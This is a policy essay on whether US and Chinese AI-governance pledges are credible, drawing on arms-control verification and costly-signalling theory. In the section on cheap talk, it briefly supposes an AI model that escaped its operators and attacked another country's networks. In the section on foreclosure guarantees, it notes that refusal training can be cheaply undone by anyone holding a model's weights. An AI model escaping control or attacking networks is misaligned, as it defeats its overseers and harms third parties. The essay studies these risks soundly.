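# Can a State's Commitments on AI Governance Be Trusted? Promises, Arms-Control Records and Verification

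## What states have promised about AI, and what it means to keep a promise

Governments have made a growing number of commitments about artificial intelligence since 2023. A few are in treaties, but most are political pledges, which have no legal force, such as a paragraph in a summit declaration or a government's own announced policy. These commitments cover subjects including human control of nuclear weapons, warnings about dangerous incidents and the testing of new models before release. Almost none of them gives outsiders a way to inspect what the state then does. Arms controllers have faced the same problem with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons for decades, and much of the evidence about whether a state will keep its word on AI comes from their experience.

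### The American and Chinese statements of autumn 2026

The United States and China began a new round of AI diplomacy when President Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson announced that Trump and President Xi Jinping had agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). As of July, the US government had not issued a parallel statement, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, an analysis of the agencies on both sides.

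Xi made a return visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Shortly beforehand, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, reports that American officials used the meeting to propose a mechanism for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents involving national security. After the visit, each government published its own summary, known as a readout. The two readouts are not required to match.

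Lonergan and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quote the September texts. Set beside the statement that Xi and President Joe Biden made in Lima in November 2024, and beside the accounts of Trump and Xi's next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the wording runs as follows:

| Occasion and subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024: nuclear weapons | "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The same point, in Beijing's own summary |
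| Washington, September 2026: talks | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", next exchange "by November 2026" | An "AI Dialogue", next exchange "in November 2026" |
| Washington, September 2026: incidents | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |
| Washington, September 2026: human control | Nothing in the passages on the dialogue and the channel | "AI must be kept under human control" |
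| Shenzhen, November 2026: human control | Humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (Bessent, in an interview) | The two countries should "ensure that AI always remains under human control" (Xi) |

"Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general, so both September texts concern the same technology. The White House reported that the two leaders had agreed to use the new term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese text kept "AI". The White House therefore announced an agreement, though a trivial one, that the Chinese document does not reflect.

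The November claim about military decisions is similar, and it is not trivial. Bessent made it on CNBC the day after the Shenzhen meeting. In the Reuters account, published by AsiaOne as *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he gives three versions of what the leaders agreed. The first is that humans take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, the second is that AI must not be autonomous in "major military actions", and the third is that no "major military operation" begins without a human. The first version would cover a drone choosing a target, and perhaps a program that routes fuel trucks. The other two would cover neither unless "major" were defined to include them, and nobody has defined it that way. A week later, Udinmwen observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side had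 explained how the arrangement would work.

Did Beijing confirm it? Not in its readouts of the meeting. In the English version, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi urges the two countries to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. The sentence comes among Xi's own recommendations, near others on trade and telephone fraud. A longer Chinese-language version, by the Xinhua reporters 杨 and 王 (2026), in *习近平会见美国总统特朗普*, includes a paragraph on what both sides agreed. It contains one concrete item, an action plan for a stable relationship. Neither version mentions the military use of AI. (The Chinese-language version does have Trump proposing cooperation on "super intelligence", alongside farm goods and energy.)

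Several explanations fit these facts, and the documents do not show which is right. The leaders may have agreed in conversation and Chinese officials may have preferred not to publish it. Bessent may have turned Xi's general sentence into a specific promise, or confused it with the Lima statement about nuclear weapons. An outsider can hold Beijing to Xi's public statement that AI should stay under human control, but the readouts do not commit China to putting a human into military decisions. A country that fielded a weapon able to choose its own targets would contradict Bessent's first sentence, but could argue that it had honoured Xi's, because an officer had switched the weapon on and could switch it off.

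The exchange of views due in November should be easier to judge because it had a date. On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. Spokesperson Mao Ning referred the reporter to the responsible department, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*. On 24 November a photo caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article by Gilad Abiri, still gave that month as the date for the round. As of early December, neither government appears to have announced that it took place.

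Officials can meet without publicity, so the silence is weak evidence that they did not. Observers can also disagree about whether a promise was kept, even one with a deadline, if nobody has specified what would fulfil it. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes AI talks between the two delegations just before the September summit, and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), the agency's first bulletin on the agreement, refers to November as the "next round", as though the series had already begun. The Bloomberg reporter, however, was asking about a first meeting. Either government could also point to the few sentences on AI at Shenzhen and call that the exchange.

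### From national policy to treaty

AI commitments differ in whom they bind and in how easily anyone could detect a breach. The loosest, from another country's point of view, is a policy that a government adopts for itself. In June 2026 the White House issued such a policy, an executive order on the most advanced AI models. According to Asia Society, the order directs national security agencies to work with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's main model-testing body, to build a secret test of models' cyber capabilities. It also encourages developers whose models cross the test's threshold to give the government up to 30 days of access before release.

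The order binds federal agencies, so an agency that never built the test would break it. A company could refuse access without breaking the order, because participation is voluntary. Hardly anyone outside the government could see a breach, because the threshold is secret and officials reportedly told CAISI in June to stop publishing its model evaluations while agencies put the order into effect. The president who issued the order, or a later one, can also withdraw it with a signature, and no foreign government would have grounds for complaint.

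A leaders' statement adds a second government that has heard the promise and may hold the speaker to it. The clearest AI example is the Lima statement of 16 November 2024, which binds the United States and China only politically, and only as far as later leaders choose to adopt it. A state would fairly clearly break it by letting a machine make the decision to use a nuclear weapon. The statement does not cover software that detects an incoming attack, or ranks the possible responses for a president with ten minutes to choose, because the decision formally remains in human hands. A breach would also be hard to detect, since nuclear command systems are among the best-kept secrets any state has. Without a spy, an intercepted document or a defector, a foreign government might learn of the breach only when the weapon was launched. Asia Society nonetheless called the Lima statement "the only concrete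 bilateral AI understanding to date", and judging by the published texts, this is still true of restraints on conduct. If Trump and Xi did agree on military decisions in Shenzhen, that would be the same kind of commitment, but without an agreed text.

Summit declarations cover more governments and usually require less of each. On 1 November 2023, at Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union endorsed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of the most capable AI systems. The signatories recognised that such systems could cause serious harm, resolved to cooperate in studying the risks, and looked forward to meeting again in 2024. It is hard to name an act that would break this declaration. A government could fund no safety research, attend the next summit and still comply with the text. The only item with a date was the follow-up meeting,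 and news reports would show whether it took place.

Treaties create legal duties for the states that ratify them. In September 2024 the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states, opened for signature its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. A party to the convention must make sure that its public authorities, and companies acting for them, use AI consistently with human rights. It may choose how to deal with the rest of the private sector. A welfare ministry that cut people's benefits by algorithm and gave them no way to challenge the decision would put its state in breach. The claimants, their lawyers, a court or the national oversight body that the convention requires could notice the breach. Parties must also report periodically on what they have done.

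The convention does not apply to national defence, however, and it lets states exclude activities that protect their national security. China took no part in negotiating it. The AI commitment with the strongest legal force therefore covers conduct that citizens can observe. The promises about weapons exist only as single sentences in readouts or as remarks in a television interview, even though breaches of them would be the hardest to detect and could do the most harm. States may well prefer this, because a vague political pledge about weapons is easy to make and does not restrict their programmes.

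### Keeping, checking and breaking a promise

Compliance means acting as a commitment requires, for whatever reason. If neither the American nor the Chinese military ever wanted to let a machine launch a nuclear weapon, both would comply perfectly with the Lima statement, but the statement would have changed nothing. A good record of compliance is therefore, by itself, poor evidence that a state would keep a promise that went against its interests.

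Monitoring is collecting information about what a state is doing, and verification is using that information to judge whether the state is complying with a specific commitment. For example, a satellite monitors missile silos by photographing them, and an analyst verifies compliance by counting the silos and comparing the total with a treaty limit. Verification therefore requires a commitment precise enough to compare the information with, and Bessent's three sentences are not precise enough. Even perfect knowledge of a Chinese or American weapon would not show whether it broke the pledge, because no one has said whether "involved" means that a person approves each strike, writes the rules of engagement in advance, or watches a screen and can abort the strike.

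Much of the monitoring in arms control relies on national technical means, the satellites, sensors and intercepts that a state uses to watch another without its help. These are suited to large objects in the open, but a human approval step is hidden in a weapon's software. A drone with that step can look identical from above to one without it. Intercepted orders or manuals might reveal the difference, if an intelligence service could obtain them and was willing to disclose what they showed.

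A state that no longer wants to be held to a commitment can leave it openly, or break it through covert breach or breakout. Exit means quitting an agreement or letting it lapse, which gives others notice. In a covert breach, the state breaks the commitment in secret while claiming to keep it. In a breakout, it moves from compliance to a prohibited capability so fast that others may not be able to respond. For nuclear weapons, analysts estimate how long a country would need to produce enough material for a bomb, which may be weeks or years. If the only thing that keeps a weapon from acting alone is a step in a program that requires a person's approval, breakout could take as long as a software update. A state could then comply fully when inspected and still remove that step before a battle.

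Some commitments restrict neither weapons nor conduct in war. Confidence-building measures, for example, are voluntary steps, such as hotlines or notifications, that reduce misunderstanding without limiting capabilities. Lonergan argues that the September 2026 steps, a dialogue and an incident channel, are measures of this kind. They would not slow either country's AI development or shift the balance between them, and they include no enforcement or verification, so Lonergan thinks it a mistake to assess them as arms control. They are better compared with the measures that Washington and Moscow adopted during the Cold War to keep accidents and misread signals from growing into a war. A memorandum on crisis communications from the same summit also fits this description. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports Beijing's announcement that the two militaries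 would sign it.

This reading seems right for September, and it lowers the amount of trust required. A state that answers a hotline loses little if its rival is lying, and a failure to answer is at least visible. But Lonergan was writing on 6 November, two weeks before Bessent's interview. A rule that humans must take part in military decisions does limit what a state may do, and would put a military at a disadvantage if machines proved faster in combat. It requires the same kind of trust as arms control, and the two governments have published nothing to support it beyond what they published for the hotline.

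### Four questions inside "can it be trusted?"

Someone who asks whether China or the United States can be trusted on military AI may want to know whether the government means what it says, whether it will change its mind, whether it can make its own agencies and companies obey, or whether it could cheat without anyone noticing. The answers can differ for the same promise, and evidence about one question often doesn't help answer another.

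Whether a state means a promise when it makes it is the hardest part to observe. A government that meant to hand battlefield decisions to machines could have approved Bessent's sentences as easily as one that did not, so theorists attach more weight to signals that an insincere state would have strong reasons not to send. Motives are a partial substitute, and here there are motives both for and against restraint. Lonergan quotes Trump's view that "whoever wins AI wins" and a Chinese five-year plan that calls for seizing the "commanding heights" of technology. Yet each government also has selfish reasons to fear a machine that starts a war by mistake. In a 2021 position paper on military AI, Chinese officials warned of miscalculation and escalation. Trump spoke against global AI regulation on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges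 U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), but a leader can oppose rules for everyone and still want a private understanding with one dangerous rival.

A sincere promise can also lapse when leaders leave office, a technology turns out more useful than they expected, or a rival pulls ahead. The first US–China government dialogue on AI took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024, led by officials from the Chinese Foreign Ministry, the State Department and the White House. It ended with very limited consensus and no agreement, according to Geopolitechs. The channel ended with the change of administration in Washington in 2025. Asia Society attributes this mainly to staffing, because generalist diplomats and White House aides ran the talks, and no institution with technical knowledge and authority over AI models had a stake in continuing them. That explanation may understate the politicians' responsibility,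 since new administrations often drop their predecessors' projects whoever staffs them. Either explanation could hold even if everyone involved was sincere in 2024.

The Asia Society analysis is mainly about whether each government can control its own side, and it describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both Washington and Beijing. In the United States, CAISI knows how to test models but cannot stop a release, while the security agencies have power but were not built to evaluate AI. In April 2026 the White House pushed out CAISI's new head after four days. In China, many ministries, the security services and the army all have a claim on the subject, and none is clearly in charge of assessing the risks of the most advanced models. Unlike hydrogen bombs, these models are built by private firms.

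This weakness affects some promises more than others. The chain of command for nuclear weapons is short, so a president who wants to keep a human in it probably can. The incident channel is more vulnerable because when a commercial model does something dangerous, the company that runs it is likely to know first, and the government can pass on a warning only if the company tells it. A government might therefore break its promise to notify only because it didn't know about the incident, but the other government would have trouble telling that apart from concealment.

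Whether anyone would notice a breach depends partly on technology and partly on how the commitment is worded, and drafting for the incident channel has barely begun. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that, as of 17 November, public statements did not identify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Without a threshold for what counts as an incident, a government that stays silent can always claim the event was too small to report, and in most cases its counterpart will never hear of it.

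Of the four, detection is special because it can make up for doubts about the others. A government that would like to cheat may comply anyway if it expects to be caught and face consequences, and one that has lost control of a contractor may learn of the breach from its rival. Where a breach would go undetected, as it probably would if the promise concerned a human approval step in a weapon's software, an observer has to rely on judging the government's intentions, how long they will last and how widely its orders are obeyed.

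## What theory says about when a promise is believable

Economists and political scientists have long studied when to believe someone who has a reason to lie. They begin with cheap talk, a statement the speaker can make without giving anything up, so that sincere and insincere states can both make it. Bessent's television remarks about military decisions and Beijing's September 2026 sentence about keeping AI under human control both come close to this. Readers can learn very little about either country's plans from such statements alone.

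Cheap talk can still be informative when speaker and listener want the same thing. Little's survey *Bayesian explanations for persuasion* gives common interest as one of five reasons why someone would believe a speaker who is openly trying to persuade them. Suppose an American official used the incident channel to warn that a model had escaped its operators and was attacking Chinese networks. Beijing could reasonably believe the warning, because Washington would have little reason to invent it. A claim that the attack was an accident would be harder to believe, because a government that had attacked on purpose would say the same thing.

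### Signals and indices

In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), the political scientist Robert Jervis distinguished signals from indices. A signal, such as a minister's speech about peace, is a word or gesture whose meaning rests on convention, so a state can produce it whether or not it is true. An index is behaviour that observers believe is tied to a state's real abilities or intentions, which makes it hard to fake. For example, moving fuel, ammunition and field hospitals to a border is an index of preparation for war, because an army needs them to fight and seldom moves them otherwise.

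A weapon's communications would be one index of whether a state is honoring a promise to keep humans in military decisions. If a drone has no data link in flight, nobody can be approving its strikes one by one. But a drone with a link may still choose its own targets. The available indices are therefore more useful for detecting a breach than for confirming compliance.

Indices can also mislead once a deceiver knows which ones its rival watches. Axelrod's *The Rational Timing of Surprise* (1979) lists double agents and sudden changes in standard operating procedures as means of deception. If an army has always called up its reservists before attacking, its neighbours learn to watch for the call-up, and the army can surprise them once by attacking without it.

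Jervis was puzzled that states rely heavily on signals that prove little. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, cites his example of President Kennedy's naval blockade during the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, which "could have been a bluff". Quek answers that such acts often carry several kinds of cost at once, some of which earlier theory had overlooked.

### Four ways to pay for credibility

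A costly signal is a statement or act that carries a greater penalty for a state planning to break its word than for a sincere one. The idea of deliberately giving oneself more to lose by breaking a promise goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling. In the 1950s, he used game theory to explain how the United States could make its threats to defend distant allies believable (Reiter 2025, *Introduction* to *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*).

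Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways a leader can make a commitment believable. A leader ties hands by creating a penalty that applies only if the leader later fails to follow through. Fearon's main example is audience costs, the punishment that voters and other domestic audiences inflict on a leader who abandons a public commitment. A leader sinks costs by taking on an expense at the outset, such as mobilising troops, that cannot be recovered whatever the leader later decides.

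A sunk cost can only reveal what a state already wants, because money already spent has no bearing on the next decision. Tied hands can change that decision, so they may restrain even a government that would have liked to cheat. According to Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, scholars often confused these two functions, signalling and commitment, before Fearon separated them.

Quek noticed that Fearon's two methods differ in when the state incurs the cost and whether the cost depends on its later conduct, and that two of the four combinations were missing. These are installment costs, which fall due in the future whatever the state does, and reducible costs, which the state incurs at the start but can recover or offset by keeping its promise. In *Decoding Intentions* (2023), CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gave AI examples of all four.

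| Mechanism | When the state pays | Does the cost depend on later conduct? | CSET's AI examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, the state pays only if it breaks its word | Policy statements, votes in international bodies, public commitments to test models |
| Sunk costs | Now | No | Licensing and registration rules for algorithms, large investments in test facilities |
| Installment costs | Later | No | Continuing verification of AI systems, accounting for the chips in data centres |
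| Reducible costs | Now | Yes, the state can offset the cost by keeping its word | Investment in models whose workings people can interpret, alternative design principles |

Quek's examples come from military threats. Building a nuclear base in an ally's territory is a sunk cost, and running it is an installment cost, which Quek estimates at about $260 million a year for a NATO base with 20 warheads. Bomb shelters are a reducible cost, because they are expensive in peacetime but reduce a country's losses in a war. Building them therefore makes a government's threat to fight more believable. For a promise of restraint, the state must instead get something back by staying peaceful.

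Some of CSET's examples are weaker than the table suggests. A government that wants its own AI to work will build test facilities whether or not it intends to honour a pledge, so the expense does little to distinguish sincere governments from the rest. Chip accounting is more useful, but mainly for what it would let outsiders see, since it costs little compared with a data centre. A state can also stop the accounting at any time. Quek finds this problem in many installment costs, because the offer to keep paying is itself a promise and may need tied hands to support it.

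It is also uncertain how well public promises bind leaders. Quek cites the historian Marc Trachtenberg's study of a dozen great-power crises, which found little evidence that audience costs were crucial in any of them. Those costs may be even lower for an AI pledge. American voters might never hear that a president had broken a promise to Beijing about targeting software, and it is hard to imagine them punishing the president if they did.

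### How much a signature should change an observer's mind

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, can measure how strongly a promise indicates sincerity. Imagine 200 governments considering an AI pledge. Half are sincere, and half would break the pledge as soon as it benefited them to do so. An outsider who cannot tell them apart should give each a 50% chance of being sincere. Suppose 95 of the 100 sincere governments sign, and 80 of the 100 insincere ones sign too, because signing is easy and refusing looks bad. Of the 175 signatories, 95 are sincere, or about 54%, so a signature raises the outsider's estimate by about four percentage points.

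Suppose instead that joining means admitting inspectors. The same 95 sincere governments accept, but only 20 of the insincere ones do. Of the 115 that accept, 83% are sincere.

The general rule is easiest to write with odds:

odds of sincerity after the act = odds before × (chance that a sincere state does it ÷ chance that an insincere state does it)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. It is about 1.2 for signing (95 ÷ 80) and 4.75 for admitting inspectors (95 ÷ 20). The formula does not include how much a government sacrifices by acting. Even an act that requires an enormous sacrifice has a ratio of 1 if both kinds of government perform it equally often, so it should not change anyone's mind.

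Refusals can be more informative than signatures. In the first example, 25 governments decline to sign and only five of them are sincere, so a refusal should lower the outsider's estimate of the chance that a government is sincere from 50% to 20%. Pledges that are easy to make may be worth collecting for this reason alone.

These figures are invented, and the assumption that 95% of sincere governments would admit inspectors is generous, since an honest state also has military secrets to protect. If only 40% would, acceptance would raise the estimate to 67% instead of 83%, and refusal would lower it only to 43%. Under the original assumptions, a suspicious rival that started at 10% would reach just 35% after seeing inspectors admitted, so two observers can reason correctly from the same event and still disagree about whether to trust the state. The share of insincere states that would admit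 inspectors is the hardest number to estimate, because those states do not identify themselves.

### Track records and the patient deceiver

The same rule applies to a state's past conduct. Kept promises are evidence of sincerity only if an insincere state would have been more likely to break them. Suppose a sincere state keeps 99% of easy promises, such as attending a summit, and an insincere one keeps 95%. If an observer starts with a 50% estimate that a state is sincere, ten easy promises kept in a row raise it to only about 60%, assuming each is an independent test. A single hard promise, which a sincere state would still keep 99% of the time but an insincere one would break half the time, raises the same 50% estimate to about 66% if kept. An observer who counts kept promises without considering how tempting it was to break them will give too much credit to states that make many easy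 promises.

The problem is worse if an insincere state plans ahead. Axelrod's 1979 article is about assets for achieving surprise, such as cracked codes, spies and double agents. Using one of these assets usually risks exposing it, so its owner must choose between using it now and saving it for something more important. In Axelrod's model, the best policy is to wait until the stakes exceed a set threshold. Britain's wartime double agents could mislead Germany about a major landing only because German intelligence still believed them when the landing came.

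Axelrod and Iliev, in *The Timing of Cyber Conflict*, later adapted the model to hacking tools. They describe each asset by its persistence (P), the chance that it survives a period in which its owner does not use it, and its stealth (S), the chance that it survives being used. The value (V) of an asset to an owner who waits for stakes of at least T is:

V = Pr(s ≥ T) × G(T) ÷ [(1 − wP) + Pr(s ≥ T) × w(P − S)]

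Here s is the level of the stakes in a given period, Pr(s ≥ T) is the chance that they reach the threshold T, and G(T) is the average gain when they do. The discount factor, w, reflects the lower value of later gains. The case for waiting is stronger when stealth is low, when persistence is high, and when a few rare events matter far more than all the others. Axelrod and Iliev think this last condition holds in international affairs.

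A reputation for honesty works much like one of these assets. Suppose that it lasts as long as the state keeps its word (P = 1), that one exposed lie destroys it (S = 0), and that w is 0.9, the figure Axelrod and Iliev use. Let the stakes in any year be 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32, each equally likely. By the formula, a government that deceives at the first opportunity gets a value of 10.5. One that waits for stakes of 32 gets 21.3, more than it would get with any other threshold. This second government keeps its word on five occasions out of six, on average. On those occasions, a rival sees exactly what a sincere government would have done, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the good record is no evidence of what the government will do when the stakes reach 32.

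Axelrod and Iliev therefore warn against judging one's vulnerability by what one sees when the stakes are low or moderate. Axelrod had drawn a similar lesson in 1979, that leaders may be most overconfident in predicting an opponent when the stakes become large. He also suggested that better observation technology might increase the potential for deception. A government with excellent satellites could, for example, come to rely on the patterns they show, and its rival could learn which patterns to stage.

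The patient deceiver is an ideal type, and real governments often lack the patience. By Axelrod and Iliev's account, China wasted a powerful means of coercion in September 2010 by halting exports of rare earths, minerals used in electronics, after Japan detained the captain of a Chinese fishing boat. China then supplied 97% of the world's exports. Japan released the captain within three days, but it and other countries began investing in production elsewhere, so the threat would never be as strong again. Leaders who expect to lose office soon have even less reason to save a deception for a successor. A long record of kept promises is therefore some evidence against impulsive cheating, but it cannot rule out a patient deception.

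Axelrod points out that treaty drafters can sometimes divide an agreement into stages with roughly equal stakes, as in a phased withdrawal of troops, so that waiting never brings either side an unusually good chance to cheat. This works when the thing being limited can be divided into similar parts. It would be harder to do for AI if one new model could be worth more than everything a state had given up before.

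### A promise about overwhelming power

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine the most extreme form of this last possibility. They imagine that the United States develops AI that outperforms humans at most or all cognitive tasks, well before anyone else. This gives it a "decisive strategic advantage", the ability to get its way through any form of power and to keep that position indefinitely. They stress that such an advantage may be impossible. But a rival that feared for its survival might start a war to prevent it, so the United States would have a selfish reason to promise never to use AI to threaten another state's existence. Patell and Guest ask what could make that promise credible.

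Their appendices model the question as a game between two states. State A, the future dominant power, is either restrained or aggressive, and only A knows which. A sends a signal, and State B then decides whether to launch a preventive war, which would hurt both sides. If B does not attack, A gains its advantage and chooses whether to exploit it.

Suppose each side would lose 10 from a war, and dominance is worth 100 to an aggressive A and nothing to a restrained one. A restrained A would accept a sunk cost of up to 10 to avoid the war. An aggressive A would accept up to 110, because peace spares it the war and also gives it the chance to dominate. A sunk cost therefore can't show that A is restrained, since an aggressive A would accept any sunk cost that a restrained one would. Installment costs fail for the same reason. Patell and Guest prove that neither kind of cost, however large, can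 separate the two types in this game.

Tying hands can succeed, but only if the penalty for exploiting the advantage is at least as large as the gain. With a penalty of 60, an aggressive A would make the promise, break it, lose 60 and still come out 40 ahead. With a penalty of 100 or more, it would leave the advantage unused. Both types of A would then promise restraint and keep the promise. B would still not know which type it faced, but it would not need to, because the penalty gives both types a reason to comply.

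Reducible costs have to meet the same condition. Patell and Guest's main example is an escrow, in which the United States hands assets to a third party and forfeits them if it breaks its word. In principle, the deposit could be as large as necessary. Their most practical suggestion is to house American AI chips in a country that the United States does not control. American companies could keep using the chips remotely, so the deposit would never have to end, and the host could seize or destroy the chips after a breach.

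These results assume that the aggressive state wants peace now and dominance later. Patell and Guest find an exception when an aggressive government would rather fight immediately than leave its advantage unused, perhaps because it fears that B will catch up. A large enough penalty can then separate the two types, because the aggressive one refuses to make the promise. The exception is not very comforting, since B responds to the refusal here by going to war.

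### Power shift and type shift

In practice, a penalty that is large today may be trivial once A has its advantage. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. Other states normally punish a promise-breaker by refusing to deal with it later, which matters little to a state that no longer needs them. Deposits have the same weakness, because a sum that looks enormous now could be worth little in an economy transformed by AI, and a dominant state might simply take its property back by force. Patell and Guest speculate about depositing things that AI would not make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts, but these seem unlikely to restrain a government that is close to dominating the world.

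Their second problem, type shift, is that leaders are replaced and can also change their minds. A rival might accept that the present American government is restrained and still worry about the one that will be in office when the technology arrives. It might also expect the prospect of dominance to make the same people more aggressive. Let p be the probability that a restrained government turns aggressive, c the cost to B of a preventive war, and V_B the harm B would suffer if A exploited its advantage. Patell and Guest show that B holds back only if:

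p ≤ c ÷ V_B

If B would lose 10 from war and 100 from domination, it can tolerate up to a 10% chance of such a change. If the loss from domination would be 1,000, the limit falls to 1%. This assumes that the penalty would not deter the new leaders. A penalty large enough to deter even the most aggressive government would also deter them, so the two problems overlap.

Power shift is a less serious problem for most existing AI pledges. Removing the human from a targeting decision might make a weapon faster, but it would not make the state immune to retaliation by other countries, so ordinary penalties could still matter if someone discovered the breach. Type shift still applies in full, since the Lima statement of 2024 has already passed from one American president to another.

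### Partial reassurance, and removing the option

Patell and Guest argue, despite their own pessimistic results, that a rival may not need complete reassurance. In the game, B is certain that A will acquire a decisive advantage. A real government would doubt whether such an advantage is possible, whether the United States is on course to get it, and whether Washington would use it against them. Suppose a rival put these chances at 50%, 50% and 60%, which multiply to a 15% risk of being dominated. If war meant a loss of 10 and domination a loss of 100, the rival would attack at any risk above 10%, so it would attack in this case. If American measures persuaded it to lower only the last figure, from 60% to 30%, the total risk would fall to 7.5% and it would hold back, although it still thought betrayal quite possible.

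By the same reasoning, measures that would fail on their own still have some value. Patell and Guest suggest appointing officials with a record of respecting other states' sovereignty, giving Congress more say over first strikes, and writing respect for sovereignty into the documents that define how American AI models should behave. They classify private diplomatic assurances as cheap talk, but think that regular contact can ease the worry about type shift, because each new government has to repeat the assurance or visibly fail to. If the rival expects to catch up eventually, the restraint only has to last until then.

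This is the most persuasive part of their case, but reassurance can backfire. Patell and Guest acknowledge that new rules for AI-derived weapons might lead a rival to think such weapons are close. In the example above, a measure that lowered the third figure to 30% but raised the other two from 50% to 75% would raise the total to about 17%.

The most ambitious alternative, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee, is to remove the option of breaking the promise. For example, the United States might build AI that lacks the most threatening capabilities, or that refuses to help attack another country's sovereignty no matter who gives the order. A rival that was sure of the guarantee would no longer have to care about American intentions or who won the next election.

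The obstacles are serious. Developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably, and anyone who holds a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can cheaply undo its training to refuse. A model that looks harmless could help scientists invent a weapon that works without AI, or help build a successor that lacks the restraint. But if the restraint had to carry over unchanged to each new generation of models, a badly chosen rule might be impossible to correct.

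A narrower guarantee might be easier to build into a weapon. Patell and Guest discuss "active shields", systems that can fire only after an enemy attacks. Such a system has to detect an attack, and both sides would have reasons to fool it. Patell and Guest consider a geographical lock simpler, because a missile that disables itself over a rival's territory needs to detect only its own location. Permissive action links, the locks that stop anyone from firing a nuclear weapon without authorisation, are a partial precedent. They restrain a rogue officer but not the government that holds the codes. A lock meant to reassure a foreign rival would have to restrain that government as well, and the rival would need to confirm that the lock was fitted, that nobody had removed it, and that there was no second arsenal without one.

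## What theory says about when inspection can replace trust

Good monitoring can make up for doubts about a rival's sincerity, but how good it has to be depends mostly on how much the rival would gain by cheating.

### How likely detection has to be

Suppose a government gains G if it cheats and nobody notices. If others catch it, it forfeits the gain and also loses L, through sanctions or a rival's rearmament. With p as the chance of detection, cheating brings it on average (1 − p) × G − p × L. Cheating does not pay when that sum is below zero, which means:

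p > G ÷ (G + L)

If a state would gain 10 by cheating undetected and lose 5 if caught, monitors need a better than 67% chance of catching it to deter cheating. If the gain is 100, they need 95%. A heavier penalty can make up for weaker monitoring, since raising the loss to 50 lowers the required chance from 95% to 67%.

The p in this condition is the chance of detection over the whole attempt, so slow violations are easier to deter. If inspectors have a 30% chance of finding a secret programme in any one year, they have an 83% chance of finding a five-year programme before it is finished, but only a 30% chance of finding a one-year programme in time.

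Monitors can also accuse the innocent. If one of 200 sites is breaking the rules, a test that catches violators 90% of the time but wrongly flags 5% of compliant sites will flag about ten innocent sites and, most likely, the guilty one. Each alarm then has only about an 8% chance of being real. A second alarm from a test of the same quality would raise that chance to about 62%, but only if the two tests' errors have different causes. If an unusual cooling system confuses both tests, for example, the second alarm adds no evidence.

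False alarms weaken deterrence too, because a state that expects punishment anyway has less reason to behave. If f is the chance that a compliant state suffers the penalty by mistake, the condition becomes:

p > (G + f × L) ÷ (G + L)

With a gain of 10 and a loss of 5, a 5% risk of wrongful punishment raises the required detection rate only from 67% to 68%, but a 50% risk raises it to 83%. Coe and Vaynman (2019) similarly say in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that deals in their more elaborate model can survive a modest rate of false alarms but become harder to sustain as the rate rises.

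### Access that reveals too much

It is odd that states so seldom agree to inspections if monitoring can deter cheating and arms races are expensive. Coe and Vaynman's explanation is that a state that opens its bases to inspectors may also show them how to attack it.

In their model, State B could secretly build a weapon. State A could respond with war, sanctions or an arms build-up, all of which are costly. Alternatively, the two could make a deal in which A gives B better terms in their other disputes for as long as B does not arm. With the notation slightly simplified, B has no reason to cheat in secret if:

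δ × [λ + τ × (1 − λ)] × S ≥ δ × λ × T − k

The right-hand side is B's temptation to cheat. In each period, secret work lowers B's payoff by k and has a chance λ of producing the weapon, which would leave B better off by T than if A had punished it. The left-hand side is what B risks by cheating. S is the surplus the deal creates by avoiding conflict, and so the most A could offer B for complying. τ is the chance that monitoring catches the work before it succeeds, and δ is a discount factor.

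With a surplus of 1, a gain from the weapon of 4, a cost of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9, monitoring must catch at least 61% of attempts if a period of secret work has a 20% chance of success, and at least 85% if the chance is 25%. A slightly faster route to the weapon therefore requires much closer monitoring.

The formula also assumes that A learns of the weapon once B has it, because B would reveal it to gain bargaining power. That assumption fits a nuclear bomb, but a government that had taken humans out of its targeting decisions would have strong reason to keep that secret, so A would have to rely more on monitoring to find out.

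B worries about what A might do with the information. Inspectors can find weak points in B's defences or recruit spies. With enough access, A might gain more by attacking than by keeping the deal, so B will refuse that much access. Coe and Vaynman call the minimum access A needs the transparency requirement and the maximum B can safely allow the security requirement. If A needs a 61% chance of detection, but any access that gives A more than a 50% chance makes B unsafe, they cannot make a deal, although both would prefer one to an arms race.

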